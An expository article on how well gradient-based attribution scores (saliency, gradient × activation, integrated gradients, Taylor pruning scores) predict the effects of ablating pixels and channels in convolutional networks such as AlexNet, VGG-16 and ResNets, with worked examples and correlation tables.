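# Gradient-based feature attribution in convolutional networks and how well it predicts the effect of ablation

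## What a gradient measures and what an ablation measures

Feature attribution assigns each part of a neural network's input or interior a number for its contribution to one output. Gradient-based methods compute this number from a derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the part's value changes. Ablation methods set the part to a value that stands for "absent", run the network again and record the change in the output. Both are common tools for convolutional neural networks, long the standard design for image recognition. Engineers use the numbers to find out why a network misclassified an image and to choose which internal parts they can delete to make it run faster.

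Gradients take far less computation than ablations, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel and internal part at once, whereas ablation needs a new run for each part. If gradients predicted the effects of ablation well, hardly anyone would need to run the ablations. How well they predict those effects depends on the shape of the network's function between a part's present value and the value used to represent its absence. Examples small enough to work by hand show the main ways the prediction can fail.

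### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of learned weights, for instance 5 pixels wide, 5 pixels high and three colours deep. Each filter slides over the image, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, sums the products and adds a learned number called the bias. The sum then goes through a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting numbers are called activations, and each filter's grid of activations is called a channel, or "feature map" in many papers. For example, a filter with positive weights in its left half and negative weights in its right half produces high activations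 where the image changes from bright on the left to dark on the right, and activations near zero where the brightness is uniform.

The next layer does the same with the first layer's channels in place of the colours. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, write the k-th channel of layer ℓ in essence as

zₗ⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(zₗ₋₁ ∗ wₗ⁽ᵏ⁾ + bₗ⁽ᵏ⁾)

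where zₗ₋₁ stands for all the channels of the layer before, w for the filter, b for its bias and ∗ for the sliding multiplication. An activation in a late layer therefore depends on a wide patch of the image and on many earlier filters. Pooling layers between the convolutions shrink the grids; max pooling, a common kind, keeps the largest activation in each small square. The number of channels can run into the thousands. VGG-16, a widely used network, has 4,224 of them in its convolutional layers.

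Fully connected layers at the end of the network combine the activations into one number per class, the class score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Attribution can start from either the score or the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. When describing how they generated images to maximise a class, they explained that they chose scores because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

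### The input gradient

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, in which every pixel of the image I has one weight. They argued that the magnitude of a weight in this model defines the importance of its pixel. A convolutional network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a particular image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, which together make up the input gradient. To make a saliency map, the researchers took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of the three colours' values at each pixel and drew the result as an image.

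Backpropagation, which is also used for training, computes all the derivatives in one pass from the score back to the pixels, applying the chain rule layer by layer. At a convolution, it multiplies by the filter's weights. At a ReLU, it passes the derivative on unchanged where the ReLU's input was positive and replaces it with zero elsewhere. At a max-pooling layer, it passes the derivative only to the largest activation in each pooling window. The gradient therefore describes the network with every ReLU and every maximum held in its current state. In a network made up only of these operations and fully connected layers, a change to a pixel that is too small to switch any ReLU or maximum changes the score by exactly the gradient times the change. A larger change may alter the score by a different amount.

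Simonyan and colleagues write that large derivatives mark the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. Even for a linear score, a pixel's derivative alone does not determine how much removing that pixel changes the score.

*Example (a).* The score S = 3x₁ + x₂ equals 2.3 when x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2. Its gradient is (3, 1), so the first feature ranks higher. But setting the first feature to zero lowers the score by 0.3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 2. The order reverses even though the model is linear, because the gradient doesn't account for each feature's value. Multiplying each derivative by that value gives 0.3 and 2, which are exactly the two ablation effects.

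Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the same point with an investment example in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose that capital after ten years equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars come from the first, although an extra dollar would return far more in the second. They call the derivative a local attribution and the contribution relative to a baseline a global one. Both are valid, and a saliency map misleads only when the reader assumes it shows the effect of removing a feature.

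### Ablation as an intervention

An early form of the experiment on convolutional networks comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, who covered portions of an image and watched the classifier's output. Ancona and colleagues reduce the procedure to single features:

effect of feature i = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0)

A positive effect means that the feature raised the score, and a negative effect means that it lowered the score. Ablating a channel is the same operation, but deeper in the network. Molchanov and colleagues multiply each channel by a factor of 1 or 0. A factor of 0 sets the channel's whole grid to zero, and the later layers compute their activations from what remains.

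In causal inference, ablation is an intervention, written do(X = x), in which an experimenter forces a variable to a value regardless of what would normally determine it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, describes setting activations in these terms and specifies that the change propagates forward through the rest of the network. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) divides the total effect of an input into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through other variables the input influences. Ordinary ablation of a channel measures a total effect, because the change can affect every later layer.

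Networks are unusually easy subjects for such experiments because an experimenter can run a trained network twice on the same image, change one thing between the runs, and subtract one score from the other to get the effect for that image without sampling error. Medicine has to estimate effects from group averages, with statistical error, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) treats the network as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable follows from its causes, and defines the causal attribution of an input neuron through interventions on it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) limits such causal claims to the algorithm's inputs, which an experimenter can change without changing the true features in the world. For example, blacking out the pixels of a boat shows only how a classifier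 depends on those pixels.

Ablation takes a lot of computing time. Molchanov and colleagues use exact ablation as their reference, which they call the "oracle", and it requires one evaluation of the training data for every channel still in the network. Testing every set of channels to find the best one to keep would be infeasible, since VGG-16 has 2 to the power 4,224 possible sets. For pixels, Ancona and colleagues mention a perturbation method that can take hours for a single image.

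### Gradient × activation, and the term it leaves out

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that multiplying the gradient by the input improved saliency maps substantially, and they identified the product as a first-order estimate of what would happen to the output with the input at zero. The derivation takes two lines. Let h be the activation of one part and S(h) the class score as a function of h alone, with everything else about the image held as it is. A Taylor expansion around the present value h, evaluated at zero, gives

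S(0) = S(h) − S′(h)·h + R

and therefore

S(h) − S(0) = S′(h)·h − R

The left side is the ablation effect with zero as the baseline. The first term on the right is gradient × activation, and R is the remainder. If S has a second derivative everywhere between 0 and h, then R = S″(ξ)·h²/2 for some ξ between 0 and h (Lagrange's form of the remainder). The error then grows with the curvature of S and the square of the activation, so the estimate is least reliable for strongly active parts.

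Molchanov and colleagues carry out this expansion for the training loss instead of a class score. They neglect R, mostly because calculating it would take too much computation, and partly because they think the ReLU tends to make the second-order term smaller. A ReLU has no curvature on either side of its kink, so the remainder of a class score is zero as long as no ReLU or maximum changes state on the way from h to 0. But removal is a large step and can cross many kinks. The second derivative does not exist at a kink, so Lagrange's formula does not apply, which weakens their second reason.

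There is a form that holds with or without kinks. Ancona and colleagues write the ablation effect as the input multiplied by the average of its derivative, where the average runs over all the values between zero and the present one and the other features stay fixed. Subtracting this from gradient × activation leaves

R = h × (gradient at h − average gradient between 0 and h)

The estimate is exact when the gradient at the present value h equals the average gradient between zero and h. It is too low when the function has flattened out by h, and too high when the function has only just begun to rise there.

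For a whole channel, the estimate is the sum of gradient × activation over all positions. (The heatmap method Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the positions first, which generally gives a different number.) The remainder then also includes the joint effects of removing many positions at once. The estimate does not account for one channel compensating for the loss of another, and Molchanov and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independence between parts that actually depend on each other.

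### Flat regions and thresholds

*Example (b).* Let the score be min(2x, 1), which rises with slope 2 until x = 0.5 and then stays at 1. At x = 1 the gradient is 0, so gradient × activation is also 0, even though the score depends only on this feature. Setting x to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, an ablation effect of 1.

A network that has more than enough evidence for a class can saturate, meaning that a slight change in any pixel does not change its output.

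*Example (c).* The opposite error occurs just above a threshold. Let the score be max(y − 1, 0), a ReLU with a bias of −1, and let y = 1.1. The gradient is 1, so gradient × activation is 1.1. Setting y to zero lowers the score by only 0.1, so the estimate is eleven times the effect. At y = 0.99, both the estimate and the effect are zero, so raising the activation by just 0.11 moves the estimate from 0 to 1.1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the same jump in a ReLU with a bias of −10. Just past the threshold, gradient × input assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the bias, for an output close to zero.

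*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2017) describes an Inception network, a 22-layer image classifier, that gave a photograph of a fireboat a probability of 0.999961 for the class "fireboat". Gradient × input, summed over all the pixels, was 0.000046. When the photograph was darkened in steps towards black, the probability stayed nearly flat until the brightness had dropped to about a fifth of the original. A good part of this flatness probably comes from the final softmax step, which keeps the probability from exceeding 1, and would be absent from the class score. At 0.999961, the softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's lead over its rivals by about 0.00004. The network also saturates internally, but 0.000046 is a poor measure of that saturation.

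Integrated gradients are a remedy for both errors. The method comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It replaces the gradient at the input with the average gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, for instance a black image, to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum. The code in the fireboat article computes the gradient at 50 evenly spaced levels of brightness, averages the results and multiplies the average by the image. With baseline 0, the attributions in examples (b) and (c) match the ablation effects. In (b), the gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1 and the attribution is 1. In (c), the gradient is 0 until y reaches 1 and then 1 for the last eleventh of the path, so the attribution is 1.1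 × 1/11 = 0.1.

They had to match. With a single feature, the average slope times the distance travelled is the total rise, and the total rise is what ablation measures. With several features the guarantee is weaker. It covers only the sum, a property with the name completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

At each point on the path, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of all the derivatives, each multiplied by its feature's distance from the baseline. Adding up these rates along the path gives the difference in score between the baseline and the input.

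Individual integrated gradients can still depart from individual ablation effects, since the path moves all the features together while ablation moves one. Take S = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Setting either feature to zero removes the whole score, so each has an ablation effect of 1, and the two effects add up to 2 in a model whose score is 1. Integrated gradients give each feature one half. Gradient × input gives 1 and 1 and so agrees with ablation here, where the more elaborate method does not. Completeness is a rule for sharing out a total, and anyone who wants to know what happens when a single part goes missing may do better without it. (Conductance, a variant for channels inside the network, divides the same total among them.)

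### What stands for "absent"

*Example (d).* In the earlier example of min(2x, 1) at x = 1, the effect relative to a baseline of 0 was 1. With a baseline of 0.25, the ablated score is 0.5, so the effect is 0.5. With a baseline of 0.5, the score stays at 1, so the effect is 0. The function, input and gradient are the same in all three cases.

Changing the baseline can also reorder features. In example (a) the effects were 0.3 and 2. Suppose the baseline is instead each feature's average over some collection of images, and these averages are 1 and 1.9. Then the effects become 3 × (0.1 − 1) = −2.7 and 2 − 1.9 = 0.1. The first feature now has the larger effect, which is negative because the feature's value is below its average. To compare a gradient estimate with such an ablation, one has to multiply the gradient by the feature's difference from the same baseline, since gradient × activation,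 as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

Setting a channel to zero has no effect on an image where its ReLUs all output zero already, even though that inactivity may be what separates a cat from a dog. Likewise, if black is the baseline, pixels that are already black get zero from ablation, gradient × input and integrated gradients, even if their blackness helps identify the object. Zero does not always mean black, since the network of Simonyan and colleagues took images with the average training image subtracted, which makes zero the average value for each pixel. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. They used all zeros for handwritten digits, because that is the background, and for DNA sequences they used either the expected frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled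 copies of the sequence.

Experiments on whole networks have not identified one best replacement value for removed channels. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared two baselines by removing progressively more channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Replacing channels with zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with their averages over the training set, which is surprising because the average ought to be less disruptive. But *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) could not reproduce this result in general. In its experiments, the better baseline appeared to depend on the activation function, the regularization (measures against overfitting) used in training, and the order of removal. Zero did better in networks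 trained with dropout, which makes sense because dropout sets the outputs of random units to zero during training.

Research on language models has tried more replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model and repeats its main experiments with averages. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare six replacements, including "resample" ablation, which inserts the activation from another randomly chosen input, and a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss. *The Hydra Effect* judges resampling probably the most principled, because it inserts only values that really occur, and warns that resampling and averaging are quite different operations. The function in example (b) shows the difference. If x is 0 on half of the images and 1 on the other half, its average is 0.5, and replacing x = 1 with that average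 changes nothing. Resampling inserts 0 half of the time, with an effect of 1, and 1 the other half, with an effect of 0, so the mean effect is 0.5.

### When an effect is fully specified

Although the network is deterministic and the experiment exact, the causal effect of a pixel or a channel is defined only once the part ablated, the baseline that replaces it, the output measured and the set of images are specified. Papers on attribution sometimes refer to the true causal effect of a pixel or a channel as though there were only one.

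An ablation can remove a pixel, a patch, one activation or a whole channel, and the effects of removing small parts do not predict the effects of removing large ones. When Ancona and colleagues covered an image with grey squares of different sizes, the resulting maps concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were larger.

The measured effect of an ablation depends just as much on which output is used. If removing a channel lowers every class score by 2, the class probabilities don't change, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The effect can also be measured on the loss, with or without its sign. Molchanov and colleagues distinguish an oracle that ranks channels by the signed change in loss from one that uses the absolute change. If removing a channel greatly reduces the loss, the signed oracle ranks it among the first to remove, whereas the absolute oracle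 ranks it among those to keep.

If a channel raises a score by 1 on half of the images and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average effect is 0 and its average absolute effect is 1.

One can try to avoid choosing a baseline by considering all values of a feature at once. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature's causal relevance as the largest difference that any two forced values of it can make to the output distribution, so a feature is irrelevant only if no intervention on it changes that distribution. In example (b), with x between 0 and 1 and relevance measured as the difference between scores, the relevance would be 1 whatever "absent" means. This measure shows whether a feature can affect the output, but not how much it contributed at its present value. It also requires a range of permitted values, and the choice of range is also partly arbitrary.

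### Measuring agreement

Once the effect is specified, a comparison produces two lists, the attributions a₁, …, aₙ and the ablation effects e₁, …, eₙ, and a coefficient for how well they agree. Pearson correlation compares the values:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(eᵢ − ē) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(eᵢ − ē)² )

where ā and ē are the two averages. It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Rank correlation compares only the orderings. Spearman's version replaces each value with its position in its list and then computes Pearson's formula on the positions. Kendall's version goes through all pairs of parts, subtracts the number of pairs that the two lists put in opposite order from the number they put in the same order, and divides by the number of pairs.

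These coefficients can disagree badly. Suppose four channels have attributions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 10, and ablation effects 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 10. Pearson correlation is 0.999, because the one large channel dominates the sums. Spearman's coefficient is 0.2 and Kendall's is 0, because the three small channels are in reverse order. The attributions correctly identify the most important channel, but someone who used them to delete the least important one would delete the wrong channel. None of these coefficients detects an error of scale, so attributions that are all eleven times too large, as in example (c), correlate perfectly with the effects.

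Deletion and insertion curves test an attribution's ranking of pixels by removing or restoring them cumulatively. For a deletion curve, an experimenter sets pixels to the baseline one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and plots the class score against the number of pixels removed. A steep early fall counts in favour of the attribution, and the area under the curve is a common summary (lower is better). An insertion curve starts from the baseline image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a fast rise and a large area are good. In example (a), deletion in the order of the gradient takes the score from 2.3 to 2.0 and then to 0, while deletion in the order of the ablation effects takes it to 0.3 and then to 0.

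A curve of the output against the number of pixels removed measures the combined effect of the removals, which can differ from the effects of removing each pixel alone. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one after another from an image of a handwritten zero, in one order based on single-pixel ablation and another based on integrated gradients. The ablation order changed the output faster at first, but the integrated gradients order did so from about 20 pixels on. They attribute this to integrated gradients having marked an area in the middle of the digit where no single pixel matters much but several together do. The area under each curve doesn't show that the faster order depends on how many pixels have been removed.

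A score can also fall for more than one reason. In their review of the field, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define importance through removal, as most of the literature does. They concede that removal also introduces unexpected noise that damages the prediction, which makes it hard to tell whether a drop comes from losing an important feature or from the noise.

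## Ranking filters for removal in AlexNet and VGG-16

Pruning a network means deleting parts of it to make it smaller and faster, which requires ranking the parts by importance. Because exact ablation is slow, researchers since the late 1980s have looked for scores that are faster to compute, and their work includes some of the earliest comparisons of gradients with ablation. The 2016 study by Molchanov and colleagues compared several such scores with the exact effect of removing each channel in AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, and in VGG-16, which has thirteen.

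### Two earlier estimates

In 1989 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To estimate this difference without removing anything, they imagined a gate α on the unit's output, with α = 1 for the normal unit and α = 0 for a removed one, and used the slope of the error E at α = 1:

E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α

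The gate α scales the unit's activation, so by the chain rule ∂E/∂α equals the gradient at the unit times its activation. Apart from the sign, this is gradient × activation attribution applied to the error E.

One test network had four inputs but needed only the first. Removing that input raised the error by 5.36 on average over 100 training runs, while the estimated increase was 0.46. The estimates for the other three inputs were between −0.03 and 0.01. The estimate for the first input was less than a tenth of the actual increase, but it was still the largest of the four, and pruning depends only on the order of the estimates.

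A year later Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, left out the first-order term altogether. They scored individual weights, and argued that training ends at a minimum of the error, where the slope is zero and only the curvature remains. They also assumed that the effects of separate deletions add up and that the error is nearly quadratic. The score of a weight u is then

s = ½ × (∂²E/∂u²) × u²

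In a network for handwritten digits with 2,578 free parameters, the sum of these scores predicted the rise in error well for up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the total. Beyond that, the predicted and actual rises diverged. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to interactions between weights, which they had ignored, and to the larger weights, for which a quadratic approximation is too crude. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, claimed that Le Cun's method often removes the wrong weights. Their method also uses the second derivatives between pairs of weights.

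### The oracle

Molchanov and colleagues started with a VGG-16 trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) to distinguish 200 bird species, using the nearly 6,000 training images in the Birds-200 dataset. After 60 passes through these images, it classified 72.2% of the test images correctly. They then removed each of its 4,224 channels individually and recorded the change in the training loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. They ranked the channels by this change and called the ranking the oracle.

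Channel-by-channel plots of the first and last convolutional layers show that many removals hardly changed the loss, a few raised it considerably and some lowered it slightly. Across the whole network, channels in deeper layers were typically less important, although every layer had some channels near the top of the ranking and some near the bottom.

Some removals lowered the loss, so the oracle could rank channels by the signed change in loss or by its absolute value. Molchanov and colleagues pruned the network in both orders, without retraining it or updating the ranking along the way. The absolute order kept training accuracy higher, even though the signed order starts by deleting channels that appear to do harm. Their explanation is that large changes add up to instability even when each one alone lowers the loss.

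This result is less surprising given that the intact network's training loss was only 0.00461. A loss of this kind cannot be negative, so no removal could have lowered it by more than that. The signed order starts with the channels whose removal promises these tiny gains, although each measurement applies only while all the other channels are in place. The absolute order uses the same measurements but starts with the deletions that change the loss least. These probably disturb the network less, so the measurements stay valid for longer.

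### The Taylor score

The cheap score that Molchanov and colleagues proposed is an absolute value too. For one channel with M positions, it is

Θ = average over images of | (1/M) × Σₘ (∂C/∂zₘ) × zₘ |

where C is the loss on one image and zₘ is the activation at position m. At each position the program multiplies the gradient by the activation. It averages the products over the positions, takes the absolute value, and only then averages over the images. Contributions from different positions in one image can therefore cancel, but contributions from different images cannot.

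Without the absolute value, the score would be useless in a fully trained network. The argument is exact when the channel ends in a ReLU. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by a positive factor multiplies every activation in its channel by the same factor, so a small change to the gate has the same effect as rescaling the weights and bias. At a minimum of the training loss, small changes to the weights don't change the average loss to first order. The slope at the gate is therefore zero, and the average of gradient × activation is zero whether or not the channel is important. In such a network, the average effect of removing a channel comes entirely from the remainder that the first-order estimate omits.

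On single images, though, the product is rarely zero. Suppose that one channel has values of 0.2 and −0.2 on two images, and another has 0.01 and −0.01. Both average to zero, but their Taylor scores are 0.2 and 0.01. Molchanov and colleagues note that the average absolute value is proportional to the spread of the products: it equals the standard deviation times √(2/π), or about 0.8. (This also requires the products to follow a normal distribution around zero.)

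The Gauss-Newton approximation, which is common in pruning, may explain why a wide spread predicts a large effect of removal. It replaces the second derivative of the loss with the square of the first. Applied to the gate, it makes the second-order estimate of the damage half the average squared product, which is 0.02 for the first channel in the example and 0.00005 for the second. If the approximation is good, the Taylor score works because it roughly measures curvature, and it is closer to *Optimal Brain Damage* than one would expect from its first-order derivation.

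Training seldom ends exactly at a minimum. *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs* (Persand, Anderson and Gregg, 2019) compared 396 scores on five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and rarely found gradients of zero. It also found that adding the first-order term to a second-order score could improve it significantly. But signed sums ranked the channels poorly, and the paper advises against them.

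The Taylor score and the oracle also differ in when they take the absolute value. The oracle takes it after averaging the change in loss over all the images, while the Taylor score takes it for each image before averaging. A channel whose effects on different images cancel therefore has an oracle importance of zero but can have a high Taylor score, so the two would not agree perfectly in such cases.

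### Agreement with the oracle

Molchanov and colleagues measured agreement with the absolute oracle by Spearman's rank correlation. They used Birds-200, Flowers-102 (images of 102 kinds of flowers) and ImageNet. The values below are correlations computed within each layer and then averaged over the layers. Weight size is a filter's mean squared weight.

| Network and images | Weight size | Mean activation | Optimal Brain Damage | Taylor |
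|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Birds-200 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, Flowers-102 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, Birds-200 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, Flowers-102 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The Taylor score has the highest correlation in four of the five rows and ties in the last. It is clearly informative but can't replace the oracle. A correlation of 0.73 means that the score accounts for about half of the variation in the oracle's ranks.

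The correlation for VGG-16 on Birds-200 also varies widely around its average. It is 0.95 in the first layer, falls to 0.54 in the eighth, and rises to 0.77 in the thirteenth, where mean activation correlates equally well. It is weakest in the middle of the network, from the fifth layer to the tenth.

Pruning depends mostly on the bottom of the ranking. Among the 10% of channels with the lowest Taylor scores in this network, the score followed the activation much more closely than it followed the gradient. The lowest-scoring channels are therefore largely those that are barely active. Setting their activations to zero is a small change, so a linear estimate of its effect is most likely to be accurate for these channels.

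AlexNet on ImageNet is the only row in which the network was pruned on its original task, and the pattern is quite different. Weight size does about as well as the Taylor score, and mean activation is almost useless. Fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. A filter that learned to detect parts of vehicles on ImageNet can keep its large weights after the network is fine-tuned on birds, even if it no longer contributes anything. Weight size would then be a poor guide to which filters matter in the fine-tuned networks, but not in the original one. Molchanov and colleagues did not test this, and they computed the ImageNet oracle from only 5,000 training images.

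All of this early evidence comes from AlexNet (2012) and VGG-16 (2014), mostly from fine-tuned networks. Some of the same researchers studied the problem again in 2019 with newer networks.

### Comparing channels in different layers

A program that prunes a whole network has to compare channels in different layers, and here the raw Taylor score fails. On VGG-16 with Birds-200 its correlation with the oracle falls from 0.73 within layers to 0.14 across all of them. Molchanov and colleagues repaired this by dividing each score by the root of the summed squares of all the scores in its layer:

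Θ̂ₖ = Θₖ / √(Σⱼ Θⱼ²)

| All layers together | Weight size, raw | Optimal Brain Damage, raw | Taylor, raw | Taylor, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Birds-200 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, Flowers-102 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet, Birds-200 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| AlexNet, Flowers-102 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

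The normalization cancels any factor that all the channels of a layer share. One such factor is the number of positions in a channel, because the Taylor score averages gradient × activation over those positions, while the first-order estimate for the whole channel is the sum. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a channel in the first layer of VGG-16 has 50,176 positions and a channel in the last convolutional layer has 196. Averaging therefore shrinks the first layer's scores 256 times more than the last layer's, which is unrelated to the effect of removing a channel. Gradients and activations also vary in scale from layer to layer, so the net distortion can favor either earlier or later layers.

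Normalizing scores within each layer removes false differences between layers, but it also removes true ones. Suppose that removing the two channels of layer A raises the loss by 4 and 3, and removing the two channels of layer B raises it by 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose also that the raw scores equal these increases for layer B but are 100 times too small for layer A, at 0.04 and 0.03. The raw ranking then wrongly places both channels of layer B above those of layer A. After normalization, each layer has the scores 0.8 and 0.6, so a program would be as likely to delete the weaker channel of A as the weaker channel of B.

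Normalization also biases the ranking towards keeping channels in narrow layers. If all the channels in a layer have equal scores, each gets 0.125 in a layer of 64 channels and 0.044 in a layer of 512. VGG-16's narrow layers are at the start, where the typical channel is also more important according to the oracle ranking. This coincidence may explain some of the improvement from 0.14 to 0.73.

On ImageNet, normalizing the weight sizes lowers their correlation with the oracle from 0.67 to 0.44, so the differences between layers must have carried real information. Raw weight size takes no images or gradients to compute, yet it agrees with the oracle better than the normalized Taylor score does (0.55). *Optimal Brain Damage* does best, at 0.72. Its formula estimates a change in loss directly, which is probably why it doesn't need normalization in most of these tests.

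Later work has not settled on a single scaling rule. In the comparison by Persand and colleagues, the best score for AlexNet used the same layer-wise normalization, while the best score for SqueezeNet, a more compact network, used none.

### From the ranking to a pruned network

Good agreement with the oracle helps pruning less than one might expect, because engineers usually retrain a network after deleting parts of it. Molchanov and colleagues pruned VGG-16 on Birds-200 one channel at a time, retraining briefly after each removal, and the Taylor score gave the highest accuracy at nearly every pruning level. On AlexNet with ImageNet, its accuracy advantage over random deletion was 1% to 10% for the same number of channels, but only 0% to 4% for the same amount of computation.

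Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested the premise that the training loss right after filters are deleted predicts accuracy after retraining. They deleted half of the filters in each pruned layer in many random combinations, recorded the training loss, retrained each network and measured its test accuracy. If the loss predicted final accuracy well, the Kendall correlation between them would be strongly negative. It was 0.01 for VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and 0.02 and 0.19 for two networks of a newer type. They found strong correlations only in a very small digit classifier with a single layer pruned. When a fifth of the layer was removed, the correlation ranged from −0.60 to −0.76, depending on which layer was pruned, and it generally weakened as the share removed grew.

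Removing a random half of the channels is harsher than removing one at a time, but deleting 10% at a time with retraining in between gave no useful correlation either. Feng and colleagues accept that the oracle is still a sound guide when the network isn't retrained afterwards. Their result therefore doesn't undermine the Taylor score as an estimate of the effect of ablation, but it limits what an engineer can do with that estimate. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) still uses the score as a baseline and reports that the best of a rival family of scores beat it on 9 of 11 additional pairs of network and dataset.

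### The stage of training

Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018), in *RePr*, found that the agreement depends on the stage of training. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, set each filter's output to zero in turn and recorded the drop in accuracy. In the early epochs (passes through the training data), the Taylor score correlated with this drop about as strongly as Molchanov and colleagues had reported (near 0.73). The correlation fell significantly as the networks converged. Their explanation is that a filter which has settled on a useful feature no longer contributes to the error, so its gradient is small, and the product of gradient and activation is small even when the activation is large.

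Shrinking all the gradients by the same factor would not change the ranking, so the trouble must come from uneven shrinking. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. An image with p = 0.5 therefore has a gradient 500 times as large as one with p = 0.999. Late in training, a few images that the network still gets wrong can dominate the Taylor score, even though removing a filter also harms performance on the many images the network has learned.

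Mozer and Smolensky had run into the same problem in 1989. One of their networks learned a rule and a single exception, with one hidden unit for each. By their count, the rule unit accounted for fifteen of the sixteen input patterns. But when they used the squared error to estimate relevance, they got 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. The network always learned the exception last, so that one pattern produced most of the remaining error and therefore most of the gradient. When they switched to the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink as the output approaches its target, the estimates became 1.49 and 0.17.

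But convergence cannot be the whole explanation. The bird classifier of Molchanov and colleagues had a training loss of 0.00461, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.995 for the right species, and the Taylor score's correlation with the oracle still reached 0.73. AlexNet almost certainly had a much higher loss on ImageNet, yet the correlation was lower. Prakash and colleagues also used much smaller networks and measured accuracy on test images, which changes only when removing a filter changes whether an image is classified correctly. Any of these differences could have weakened the correlation. Computing both kinds of oracle for one network at several stages of training would separate their effects.

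## Residual networks and the effect of batch normalization

AlexNet and VGG-16 are plain stacks of layers. Most later convolutional networks also have skip connections and batch normalization, and both affect how well a gradient predicts the effect of removing a channel. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) revised the Taylor score for these newer networks and again compared it with the measured effect of removal. On ImageNet, the rank correlation rose above 0.93. On a smaller network, the correlation fell from 0.955 to 0.275 when they took the gradient just before a normalization layer instead of just after it.

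### The two new components

A residual network (ResNet) consists of blocks of two or three convolutions. A skip connection carries a block's input x around the convolutions and adds it to their output F(x), so the block passes on x + F(x). Ablating a channel inside the block changes F(x) but not x. Gradients pass backwards through the addition unchanged, which makes very deep networks such as the 101-layer ResNet-101 easier to train. DenseNet, a related design, concatenates the channels of many earlier layers as input to each layer instead of adding them.

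Batch normalization rescales each channel separately. Networks train on small groups of images, or mini-batches. For each channel, the normalization layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the values x over all the images and positions in the mini-batch, and outputs

y = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned. Whatever the scale of x, the output has mean β and a standard deviation close to |γ|. At inference, the layer normally uses running averages of μ and σ² stored during training. It then only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so engineers can fold it into the preceding convolution, as *Holistic Filter Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes.

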